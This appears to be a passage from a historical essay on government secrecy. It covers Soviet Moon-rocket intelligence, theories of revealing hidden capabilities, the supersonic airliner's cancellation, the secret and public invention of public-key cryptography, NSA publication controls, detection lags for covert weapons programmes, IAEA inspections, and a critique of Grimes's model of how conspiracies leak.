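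The CIA issued neither report. Stevens suspected that Albert Wheelon, who ran the agency's science directorate, wanted to protect Apollo. Keldysh's remark had already led to press claims that NASA was "racing itself", while NASA's head, James Webb, was telling people there was evidence of a Soviet competitor. Wheelon did not remember intervening, and said he would only have wanted to be sure of the facts. Stevens conceded that his evidence was weak, so caution alone could explain the CIA's decision. But this left Webb with a problem, because the case for Apollo depended partly on a Soviet rival that the public could not see.

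In 1965 analysts estimated that the newest Soviet rocket, the Proton, had about 2.5 million pounds of thrust. They thought a Moon landing would need about 5 million, so the Soviet Union would have to build a much larger rocket. In December 1967 the CIA told President Johnson that a satellite had photographed such a vehicle on a pad at Complex J. It was about 320 feet tall, a little shorter than the American Saturn V, according to The Space Review. American analysts hedged about whether a Soviet landing programme existed until an intelligence estimate in June 1969, almost five years after the Soviet decree, according to The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 4)*.

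Satellites detected buildings more reliably than brief events. American surveillance apparently missed the failed first launch of the N1 on 21 February 1969, although British intelligence recorded it. The June estimate therefore reported no evidence of major technical difficulties. About a month after the July explosion, an interpreter found the wrecked pad on CORONA film, as Vick and Day describe in *A taste of Armageddon (part 2)*.

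The CIA also learned more about people who published than about those who did not. Its December 1964 report on Soviet space medicine listed more than a hundred researchers, because doctors wrote for journals and attended conferences. The report mentioned Korolev once, in passing, and analysts did not understand how important he was.

The United States did not publish its satellite photographs of the Soviet Moon rocket either, because it wanted to hide what its cameras could see. The Soviet Union was hiding a failure, so both governments withheld evidence of the rocket from the public for two decades.

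### When states reveal a capability

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, the political scientists Green and Long (2020) propose a theory of when a state reveals a secret military capability. The theory covers what they call clandestine capabilities, which depend on a weakness that the rival might fix if it knew. Green and Long (2017) point out in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that a tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but a cyberattack on missiles may not. A clandestine capability cannot deter anyone while it stays hidden, but revealing it may allow the rival to counter it.

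In International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Austin Long explains that whether a state reveals or hides a capability depends largely on whether it has other ways to do the same job and how quickly a rival could respond. A state is most likely to reveal a capability that it could replace and that the rival would take years to counter, and most likely to hide one that has no substitute and that the rival could easily defeat.

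Green and Long expect a state to gain most from disclosing a secret capability during a long peacetime competition, when the disclosure can influence what its rival decides to build. In a major war, the state would use the capability instead. In a crisis, the rival might back down, fix the weakness that the disclosure exposed, and return to the dispute two years later.

Their main example is the American ability to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States kept this ability secret, because it gave unique warning of a major war and the Soviet Union could counter it fairly easily if it found out. John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, revealed it to the Soviet Union, which built longer-range missiles so that its submarines could stay close to home. By the 1980s the Americans had recovered much of the ability and spoke about it publicly, even in testimony to Congress. They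 were confident that the Soviet Union would struggle to build quieter submarines, and wanted to discourage it from competing.

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that a state can partly reveal a weapon, showing what it does while hiding how it works. In the terms used for the atomic bomb, only the weapon's content is then secret. Green and Long had themselves described such a case in 2017. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft were effective but apparently fed it false information about how they worked.

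The theory does not strictly apply to Apollo, because a Moon landing does not exploit a Soviet weakness, but its reasoning fits Kennedy's choice quite well. Publicity brought prestige, and the Soviet Union could counter it only by winning a race that Kennedy had deliberately made long. The secrecy of CORONA also fits, because its photographs were hard to replace and fairly easy to counter.

The Soviet case fits less well, because the available evidence does not show that Soviet leaders hid their landing programme to avoid provoking a strong American response. They had reason to do so, since proof of the programme would have helped Webb defend his budget, but they kept almost all their rocket engineering secret anyway.

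The theory is mainly about what a rival government will do, so it also cannot explain the denials after 1969. By then the United States had won and the CIA knew about the N1, so secrecy protected the Soviet Union's reputation with the public at home and abroad rather than any advantage over its rival. The theory also treats disclosure as a decision leaders make about each capability, whereas NASA's openness came largely from a law and a budget process that already existed.

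### The supersonic airliner

Openness also lets people at home stop a programme, as happened with the American supersonic transport, a planned faster-than-sound airliner. Kennedy committed the government to it in 1963, and by 1971 its development had cost nearly $1 billion, according to *Advice and Dissent*.

Opponents had years to organise. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, traces the early opposition to one man, Bo Lundberg. From about 1966 the Harvard physicist William Shurcliff led it through his Citizens League Against the Boom, named after the shock waves that supersonic aircraft make on the ground. A broader coalition took the fight to Congress in 1970. Congress then voted on the funding repeatedly:

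- In 1970 the Senate voted 52–41 to remove the money. Negotiators from the two houses put it back, and on 29 December the Senate rejected their compromise, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *A Note About the Fiscal 1971 Act* (2023).
- In March 1971 the House voted 215–204 against the airliner, and the Senate followed by 51–46, despite pressure from the administration, labour unions and industry, as The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* reported.
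- On 12 May the House voted 201–195 to revive the project, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 51* (1971). A week later the Senate removed the new money, $85.3 million, by 58–37, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54* (1971).

In a 1971 press report held in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, supporters mainly cited national prestige and jobs, while opponents warned that the aircraft might damage the upper atmosphere and cause more skin cancer. Suisman thinks the opponents won mainly because of sonic booms. According to HistoryNet, the Senate mostly debated whether the airliner made economic sense. Both could be right, because an aircraft too loud to fly at full speed over land would have fewer profitable routes.

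Because the project was public, its critics had information about the sonic booms, a published funding request to attack and a series of votes to influence. This openness did not make cancellation inevitable, since Apollo was also public, expensive and often unpopular. But Apollo only had to reach the Moon, while the airliner also had to make money for the airlines that bought it. After Congress had refused the funding, President Nixon appealed to American pride in exploring the unknown, much as Apollo's supporters had, in a statement printed by The American Presidency Project (1971).

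Secrecy might not have saved the airliner either. The Soviet leadership gave up on the N1 rocket in the 1970s after all four launches failed. Soviet citizens had no part in that decision, because their government had never told them the rocket existed.

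## 1970–1997: cryptography invented in secret and again in public

A government can hide a mathematical idea more easily than a Moon rocket, because an idea needs no launch pad for satellites to photograph. But outsiders can still think of the same idea themselves. Between 1970 and 1974, three mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency that succeeded Bletchley Park, secretly invented public-key cryptography. By 1977 American academics had independently found and published the same methods.

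### Agreeing on a secret in public

Traditional ciphers need a key, a secret number or word that both sides use to lock and unlock their messages. Someone has to deliver the key beforehand, for instance by courier. In *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), Diffie and Hellman pointed out that delivering keys this way becomes impractical on a large computer network. A network of n users has (n² − n)/2 possible pairs, so 1,000 users all writing privately to one another would need 499,500 keys.

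Public-key cryptography removes the need to share a secret in advance. In one version, each user publishes a key for locking messages and keeps a different key for unlocking them. In another, two people exchange numbers in public and both arrive at the same secret key. Here is a small example of the second version:

1. Alice and Bob publicly agree on the numbers 23 and 5.
2. Alice secretly picks 6. She calculates 5⁶, which is 15,625, divides it by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 8.
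3. Bob secretly picks 15. He divides 5¹⁵ by 23 and sends Alice the remainder, 19.
4. Alice divides 19⁶ by 23 and gets a remainder of 2. Bob divides 8¹⁵ by 23 and also gets 2, which is now their shared key.

They get the same answer because both have in effect raised 5 to the power 6 × 15. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19, but needs Alice's 6 or Bob's 15 to calculate the key. The eavesdropper could try every possibility with numbers this small, but no known method would let an ordinary computer find the key in a reasonable time if the numbers were hundreds of digits long.

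### GCHQ's head start

James Ellis of GCHQ got the basic idea in 1969 from a 1940s Bell Labs paper, according to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*. In the Bell Labs scheme, the receiver added noise to a telephone line and then subtracted it, so the sender needed no key. Ellis proved in 1970 that a cipher could work in a similar way, but his version relied on large tables and was impractical, according to Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*.

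In 1973 Clifford Cocks found a practical method based on prime numbers. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is extremely hard, so a user can publish the product and keep the primes private. Malcolm Williamson added the key exchange shown above in 1974. GCHQ called this work "non-secret encryption" and classified it.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University and Ralph Merkle, who had found a partial solution, had no access to the British papers. In June 1976 Diffie and Hellman presented the general idea at a conference without a practical way to carry it out. Bomgardner, in *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article for the NSA's history centre, reports that Ellis read their work and wrote in July that the pair had little idea how to make it practical. A month later they had worked out the same key exchange as Williamson. In October, shortly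 before their paper came out, an NSA official summarised the damage in a memorandum entitled "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret".

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then found Cocks's method, now called RSA after their initials. *Scientific American* described it in August 1977, and 7,000 people wrote in to request the technical report.

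| Invention | At GCHQ | In public | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general idea | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About six years |
| The method based on primes | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | About four years |
| The key exchange | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About two years |

The NSA had missed a chance to interfere with RSA. The National Science Foundation had sent the agency Rivest's grant application for comment. According to an internal NSA history, the wording was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat". Blocking the grant might not have gained much time, because Diffie and Hellman had already told every interested mathematician what to look for.

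GCHQ kept quiet for another two decades about having been first. Diffie had evidently heard something by 1982, when he took Ellis to a pub in Cheltenham, GCHQ's home town, and asked him how he had invented non-secret encryption. Ellis replied that Diffie had invented it, and asked who had said otherwise. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that GCHQ put the first of its six papers online in December 1997, and that Diffie accepted the British claim. Ellis had died that November. In 2016 GCHQ's director published two of Ellis's papers from 1970 to accompany a speech at MIT, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*.

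### The NSA tries to stop publication

The NSA feared that foreign governments would learn how weak their ciphers were and adopt ones it could not break. According to its internal history, the agency "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public".

In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published Hellman's papers, received a letter from a member, J. A. Meyer. He warned that cryptography came under arms export rules, so authors could face prosecution for publishing without government approval. He gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA.

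According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publishing was legal and that the university would defend him, but could not go to jail in his place. Hellman and two students, Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to speak at a symposium at Cornell University on 10 October. The lawyer thought a long court case would be harder on students than on a tenured professor. Hellman therefore presented the students' papers while they stood beside him on stage, and the government did nothing.

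A Senate committee concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative. The NSA's history supports this conclusion but also records that he had been promoting the idea inside the agency, where it was one of several under discussion. In January 1979 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, said accusations that the agency was trying to suppress academic work were "baseless", a claim that is hard to reconcile with the agency's own history.

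Hellman had tried to stay out of the NSA's way by asking which topics to avoid, but its staff would not tell him. Their refusal was understandable, because a list of topics would have revealed what the agency cared about. Wartime censors had faced the same problem when they asked newspapers not to mention atomic energy.

### The secrecy orders of 1978

The NSA had stronger legal authority when an inventor applied for a patent, because a 1951 law had extended the wartime secrecy orders into peacetime. Mitchel Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) describes two cases. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied through an affiliated foundation for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office threatened Davida with two years in prison and a $10,000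 fine if he disclosed how the device worked. It also sealed an application for a cheap voice scrambler from a group of Seattle inventors led by Carl Nicolai.

Both inventors protested publicly, and the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October. In *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978), Bremer says inventors usually got such orders lifted by showing that the material was already in print. The Wisconsin side never filed a formal appeal, and Bremer thought the university administration's contacts had got Davida's order lifted.

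Inman later called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, since the material was already public. He had approved the Nicolai order himself after his staff disagreed, on the principle that doubtful cases should go in favour of national security. Howard Rosenblum, a senior NSA official and one of the objectors, argued that the scrambler used well-known techniques and it was "too late to try to close the door", according to an NSA article quoted in Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). If Rosenblum was right, secrecy could no longer prevent anything, so Inman's principle did not justify the order.

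*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, quotes an interview in which Inman said there would have been no secrecy order if Davida had published in a journal. The orders could therefore stop inventors who applied for a patent, but not academics who published without applying for one.

### Voluntary review

Inman wanted a law like the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the government classify private work on nuclear weapons. Neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted to give the Pentagon more control over research, and the proposal failed. In 1980 a group of academics, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer began looking for a compromise.

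The group recommended that authors send their manuscripts to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency would suggest any changes or delays and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a ruling from five people, three chosen by the President's science adviser and two by the NSA's director. Nobody had to take part or obey the result. Davida was the only member to dissent, partly because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

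By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. It still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get through. The review system lasted about a decade and then broke down, Inman recalled, because cryptography had acquired so many uses. Gregory Breit's voluntary review of fission papers in 1940 had the advantage that most physicists by then accepted that Germany was a threat, whereas cryptographers in the 1980s worked in peacetime and had customers waiting.

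The NSA also tried to influence research funding. In 1980 it offered to fund Adleman's work in place of the NSF. He refused, fearing that the agency would classify his results. The NSF funded the work instead, on condition that he report anything that might need classification and delay publishing it for up to 60 days.

The damage seems to have been smaller than the NSA expected. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments encrypted less of their traffic than he had feared, because for years hardly anyone wanted the new systems. He also said he would now be more interested in how quickly researchers could protect company secrets. Inman was defending his record, but this part of his account is more believable because it counts against his earlier position.

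### The Progressive case

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In 1979 the government used this law against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about the hydrogen bomb. Morland said he had taken everything from unclassified sources.

First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts how Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked the article on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He accepted that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would damage press freedom, but thought a mistaken ruling in its favour could lead to nuclear war. While the magazine appealed, several newspapers printed letters containing the disputed information, including one that the Department of Energy had classified. The government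 then abandoned the case, the appeals court cancelled the injunction, and the magazine published the article in November.

The appeals court therefore never decided whether the government could suppress an article assembled from public sources. The injunction delayed publication by about eight months, but the lawsuit gave readers a reason to think Morland had got something right.

### When outsiders also need equipment

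These cases suggest that an idea stays secret only until a capable outsider finds it, however well its owner guards the documents. The more outsiders are looking, the sooner that is likely to happen. If each research group has a 5% chance per year of finding the idea, it will stay secret for 20 years on average with one group looking, and for about two and a half years with ten groups looking independently. The owner usually can't do this calculation, because it doesn't know who is looking or how close they are. A month before Diffie and Hellman succeeded, Ellis had read their work and still thought they were stuck.

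Cheaper equipment drew more people outside government into cryptography in the 1970s by giving them both the means to work on it and a reason to do so. According to the NSA's history, serious cryptography had once needed resources only governments could afford. Diffie and Hellman wrote that cheap digital electronics had made strong encryption affordable for cash machines and computer terminals.

Where equipment stays scarce, fewer groups can turn an idea into a working result, and the owner is more likely to know who they are. Louis Turner predicted on paper in 1940 that a reactor could make the material for a bomb, but physicists needed a particle accelerator to produce plutonium and test its properties. AI methods may fall in between, since anyone can think of one but testing it at full scale takes a lot of compute.

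Scarcity of equipment doesn't help much against a rival state that already has the equipment or can afford to build it. The Soviet Union could build reactors once its leaders decided to pay for them, so rediscovery would eventually have limited American nuclear secrecy even without spies. Having the equipment doesn't guarantee the right answer, however, since German scientists had it and still mismeasured carbon.

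Results that depend on long trial and error are also harder to rediscover than a general principle. During the Second World War the US Navy developed a paint that let ships stay at sea for 18 months without losing much speed, up from about six months. In 1950 a Navy patent lawyer told Congress he could give anyone a barrel of the paint and they would not be able to copy it in any reasonable time. He still wanted a secrecy order on the patent application because it contained the whole recipe.

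Scarce equipment can preserve an advantage even after a method is public. The NSA sought such an advantage with the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that the government published in 1977 for banks and its own offices. The agency tried to persuade IBM, which designed the cipher, to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the final version had 1/256 as many as the 64-bit one. The NSA wanted an attack to be possible only for someone with very expensive machines. Academic critics estimated that an attack would cost about $9 million, which most criminals couldn't afford but another government could.

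## 1973–2016: hidden weapons programmes and how they were found

Several states hid nuclear or biological weapons programmes for years, even though such programmes need laboratories, factories and often foreign suppliers, and so should be much harder to hide than a mathematical idea. Most of these states had joined treaties banning the weapons, and some continued the work while international inspectors were visiting other buildings in the same country.

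### Nine cases and their detection lags

The table gives the detection lag for each case, which is the time from the start of a covert programme until outsiders are first known to have had strong evidence of it. Some of the real lags may be shorter, because intelligence agencies don't announce everything they find.

| Programme | Start | Discovery | Detection lag | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
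| Soviet Union, Biopreparat (germ weapons) | 1973–74 | 1989 | About 15 years | A defector |
| Iraq, germ weapons | 1974 | 1995 | About 21 years | Purchase records, then Iraq's admission |
| Iraq, nuclear weapons | About 1982 | 1991 | About 9 years | Inspections after Iraq lost a war |
| South Africa, nuclear weapons | About 1974 | 1977 | About 3 years | Satellite images of a test site |
| Libya, uranium enrichment | About 1995 | 2003 | About 8 years | Intelligence on its suppliers and a seized cargo |
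| Iran, Natanz enrichment plant | About 2000 | 2002 | About 2 years | An exiled opposition group |
| Iran, Fordow enrichment plant | About 2006 | 2009 | About 3 years | Western intelligence |
| Syria, reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | About 6 years | Photographs obtained by Israeli intelligence |
| North Korea, Yongbyon enrichment plant | 2009 | 2010 | Under 2 years | North Korea showed it to American visitors |

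The seven nuclear entries use commonly cited dates, and several of the start dates are rough. The median of the nine lags is six years, or eight if South Africa's programme is counted as hidden until 1993, when the country's president admitted that it had built bombs.

The shortest lags between start and discovery are for single buildings rather than whole programmes. Outsiders learned of Iran's Natanz plant soon after construction began, but Iran had been working on enrichment since the mid-1980s, so the whole programme stayed hidden for about 17 years. In 2002, American officials had likewise accused North Korea of enriching uranium, eight years before it showed outsiders the plant at Yongbyon.

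### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the late 1920s. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making them, and then expanded the work. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, dates the founding of Biopreparat to 1973 and 1974. Officially it was a civilian organisation for biotechnology and medicines, but civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of its 52 sites. Davis thinks Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and the Ministry of Defence's own institutes another 15,000. Other estimates for Biopreparat range from 30,000 to 40,000.

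The treaty gave countries no way to check whether others were complying. According to slides from CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, Britain's draft had included verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it. When the Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975, it stated that it had no biological weapons. Membership also let Soviet diplomats deflect American protests about suspicious events by replying that the Americans were harming the treaty.

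Biopreparat officials used layers of cover stories. They told local people that an institute did civilian research, and told many of its staff that it was secretly developing defences against germ weapons. Only people with a special clearance officially knew that the work was offensive. At Vector, a large virus research institute, 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance. Many others probably guessed, since Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, remarked that even a beginner would have understood what the work was for.

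The KGB, the Soviet security service, had two departments in every institute to control documents and communications. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported that the convention had come into force but did not print the articles containing the ban. Biopreparat scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about the convention. Scientists at the military institutes knew about it, and their superiors assured them that the Americans were cheating too.

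Very few senior officials knew about the programme either. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that it was even more highly classified than the nuclear programme, because the treaty made it illegal and the state could never acknowledge it. He points to a two-volume study of Soviet military planning, based on interviews with senior planners and analysts between 1990 and 1993, in which the words "biology" and "biological" never appear.

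Western governments also made little effort to look for hidden biological weapons programmes. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and according to Davis, governments then closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and let their experts retire or move on. He calls the result "nuclear blindness", the assumption among officials that only weapons with a large explosion mattered. In 1979 a senior British official described the biological threat as "nebulous".

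That same year an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat (Hoffman, 2010, *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*). The outbreak made American officials suspicious, but they could not infer from an accident at one laboratory that dozens of civilian institutes were involved.

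The discovery came from one man, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989 (Zilinskas says March). According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed a programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, added more details when he defected in 1992.

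Even then, the British and American governments did not tell the public, but protested privately in Moscow on 14 May 1990. Hoffman's documents show that Soviet officials had already been arguing about how much to admit. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov opposed exchanging information with the Americans because it would contradict years of denials. When Alibek brought the official reply to the protest to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." The first British and American visitors toured Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the programme in 1992. The Spectator (1993) said that no British newspaper or magazine had previously printed Pasechnik's name. The public therefore learned of the programme about three years after the British government did.

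Until 1971 the United States ran a deception campaign suggesting that it still had a hidden germ-weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" that may have strengthened the Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. But according to the CISSM slides, the available Politburo documents do not mention the campaign, so its effect is uncertain.

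### Iraq

Iraq hid its nuclear programme from inspectors who regularly visited the country. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Each of these states must also sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations. The state declares all its nuclear material and where it is kept, and inspectors measure the material to check that none is missing.

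IAEA safeguards work well at the sites a state declares. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no case in about fifty years of a state trying to divert enough material for a bomb from a safeguarded site. But a state can pursue a bomb at sites it does not declare. Iraq did some of its secret work in buildings next to the ones the inspectors visited. The IAEA learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after an American-led coalition defeated Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. If Iraq had not brought on that war by invading Kuwait, the programme might well have stayed hidden for longer.

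Baker lists several explanations that experts give for this gap, though he warns that the experts offer little evidence. The negotiators assumed that national intelligence agencies would find secret plants and report them. They thought most countries lacked the skill to build everything a bomb programme needs. They also believed that governments would never let inspectors go wherever they liked, and that the IAEA had no good way to look for hidden sites. Iraq showed that the first assumption was wrong, and the others had become outdated.

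Iraq's germ-weapons programme had a civilian cover much like Biopreparat's. By Iraq's own account, the programme began in or before 1974. Davis reports that an ostensibly civilian body, the State Organization for Trade and Industry, ran it at first. Outsiders still know little about its first ten years. When Iraq expanded production in the late 1980s, it took equipment from nominally civilian facilities, such as vaccine plants.

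After the war, the United Nations set up a special commission with much stronger powers than the IAEA had previously had, and Iraq was in no position to refuse it entry. The commission still needed about four years to get Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons. Purchase records were important evidence because Iraq could not control foreign suppliers' files as it could control what its scientists told the inspectors. *FDA Experience with Medical Countermeasures under the Animal Rule* recounts that the inspectors learned Iraq had ordered tons of growth medium, a common laboratory supply, from a British company, while its hospitals used only about 200 kilograms a year.

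Outsiders can also mistake an abandoned programme for an active one, as later happened with Iraq. Davis wrote in 1999 that the commission had no confidence that Iraq had given up its biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had abandoned the programme in the 1990s. A state that has lied for twenty years finds it hard to prove that it has ended a programme, and gaps in its records can look like evidence that the programme continues.

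### What the Additional Protocol changed

After 1991 the IAEA began using powers that it already had but had not exercised, such as taking samples from the surroundings of a site to look for traces of nuclear work. It also drew up the Additional Protocol, a second agreement that each state can choose to sign on top of its original one. Baker describes three main changes:

- A state has to declare more. The list includes all buildings on a nuclear site, uranium mines, closed nuclear facilities, factories that make certain equipment, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material.
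- Inspectors can visit any of these places, normally with 24 hours' notice.
- Inspectors can ask to take environmental samples anywhere else in the country. The state may say that it cannot provide access, but it then has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in some other way, for example at a neighbouring location.

The longer declarations help even when a state lies. Failing to declare an equipment factory, which might have broken no rule under the old system, is a violation under the protocol, and a state rarely has an innocent reason for the omission.

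The protocol gave the IAEA the right to follow up tips from national intelligence services, but not its own way of searching a whole country. Baker concludes that the agency still depends on those tips to know where to look, and that nothing else could replace them. The right to follow them up matters because other governments may distrust an accusation from one country's spies but accept a finding by international inspectors.

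Baker reviews the record and strongly favours the new inspection system over the old one, but the new one has had few tests. He cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the older agreements, inspectors missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, as well as weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. They caught only North Korea early, when their first inspections showed that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. None of the seven acquired a bomb while a member, although North Korea did after withdrawing.

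Baker finds no known major failure of the Additional Protocol. He also knows of no state that tried to build a secret plant for making nuclear material while the protocol was in force there, so the lack of failures may mean that the protocol deters cheating, or only that states that plan to cheat avoid signing it. The closest thing to a test was in Iran, where samples from three undeclared sites contained processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain. The protocol is also slow to produce conclusions. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared activities existed in 60 of the 132 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force.

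### Grimes's model of leaks

People who doubt that a large secret can last often point to the number of people involved. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this intuition into a formula, mainly to show that conspiracy theories such as a faked Moon landing are implausible. Suppose that N people know a secret, and that each has a small chance p per year of exposing it, whether deliberately or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is

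φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treats φ as the rate at which exposures happen. If the number of people stays constant, the chance that the secret comes out within t years is then

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

He estimated p from three secrets that did come out, assuming that by then the chance of exposure had reached at least one half.

| Case | People (upper estimate) | Years until exposure | Estimated p per person per year |
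|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest leak rate, an assumption that favours the conspirators. At that rate, a secret that about 2,500 people know has a 5% chance of coming out within five years. The risk stays that low for a century only if no more than 125 people know.

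The Manhattan Project's peak workforce of about 130,000 makes a useful test:

1. The chance that nobody exposes the project in a given year is 0.99999591 to the power 130,000, or about 0.59.
2. The yearly rate φ is therefore about 0.41.
3. Over the three years from August 1942 to August 1945, L = 1 − e^(−0.41 × 3), or about 71%.

The formula therefore gives a 71% chance of exposure. But most of the workers did not know what they were making, so they could not have revealed it. If only 1,000 people knew the purpose, the chance falls to about 1%. The model is of little use until someone decides whom to count, and the number of people who knew the purpose is the hardest figure to find in a compartmentalised programme.

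Because φ is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so the modelled chance of exposure takes at least three years to reach 95%, even for a secret that everyone on Earth knows. Grimes's results for the largest conspiracies, between 3.15 and 3.70 years, are all just above this minimum. Using N × p as the yearly rate would remove the minimum and raise the figure for the Manhattan Project to about 80%.

Readers found a different mistake within days of publication. Grimes had also modelled secrets whose keepers gradually die, and his graphs showed the chance of exposure rising and then falling. A commenter, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that this is impossible, because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. In March Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced φt with the sum of φ over the whole period, which allows for a changing number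 of people:

L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt), with the integral running from 0 to t

The results for a constant number of people did not change, but the corrected version is better for the Manhattan Project because its workforce grew. If the workforce had risen steadily from zero to 130,000 over the three years, the chance of exposure would have been about 49%. Grimes used the corrected form again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

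In the same discussion, another commenter, Martin Robbins, objected that three cases are too few to estimate a general leak rate, especially when one rate is more than 50 times the others. The journal's editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. This is a fair defence of trying the method, but the lowest of three rates may still be much too high for other secrets.

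### The secrets nobody exposed

The most serious problem is how Grimes chose his cases. He could only study secrets that came out, so he had no cases with an exposure rate of zero, and this biases his estimate of the leak rate upward.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Grimes's three cases add up to about 350,000 person-years of secrecy, with three exposures, or roughly nine per million person-years. The number of secrets that never came out is unknown, but ten as large and long-lasting as PRISM would add 1.8 million person-years and no exposures. The rate would then fall to about 1.4 per million, a third of Grimes's lowest estimate.

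Grimes acknowledges that his sample may bias p upwards, but thinks his other choices more than offset this. For example, he counted the NSA's entire staff as knowing about PRISM, although far fewer probably did. If only 1,000 knew, the true rate for that case would be 30 times higher. This error does lower the estimate, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out, since one depends on how many people knew about PRISM and the other on secrets that nobody can count.

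The model gives an equally wide range of answers for Biopreparat. With 50,000 people and the lowest leak rate, the chance of exposure within 15 years is about 94%. If Biopreparat had cleared the same share of its staff as Vector, only about 360 people would officially have known the purpose, and the chance would be about 2%. The true figure is probably in between, because people without clearance could guess the purpose, so Biopreparat's long survival neither confirms nor refutes the model.

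The model also assumes that any leak ends a programme's secrecy, but someone has to hear the leak, believe it and pass it on. The Manhattan Project, for example, leaked many times and still stayed secret from the public.

### How often outsiders find hidden programmes

Nobody can calculate what share of all covert programmes outsiders discover within, say, ten years, because nobody knows how many remain hidden. Inspectors who could check only declared sites caught one of the seven known offenders among the treaty's members. In the nine cases above, detection typically took six to eight years, with a range from under two to about 21. The typical lag for all programmes could be longer, because this sample excludes any that are still hidden.

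There is some reason to think that few large, successful nuclear weapons programmes are missing from the record. Baker points out that states want these weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, which they get only if others know about them. Of the ten states thought to have built a bomb, only Israel and South Africa did not announce it quickly. New leaders also sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. But states have no reason to boast about a failed programme, and a state that has signed the Biological Weapons Convention cannot admit to a germ weapon without admitting that it broke the treaty. Hidden programmes of these kinds are therefore more likely to be missing.

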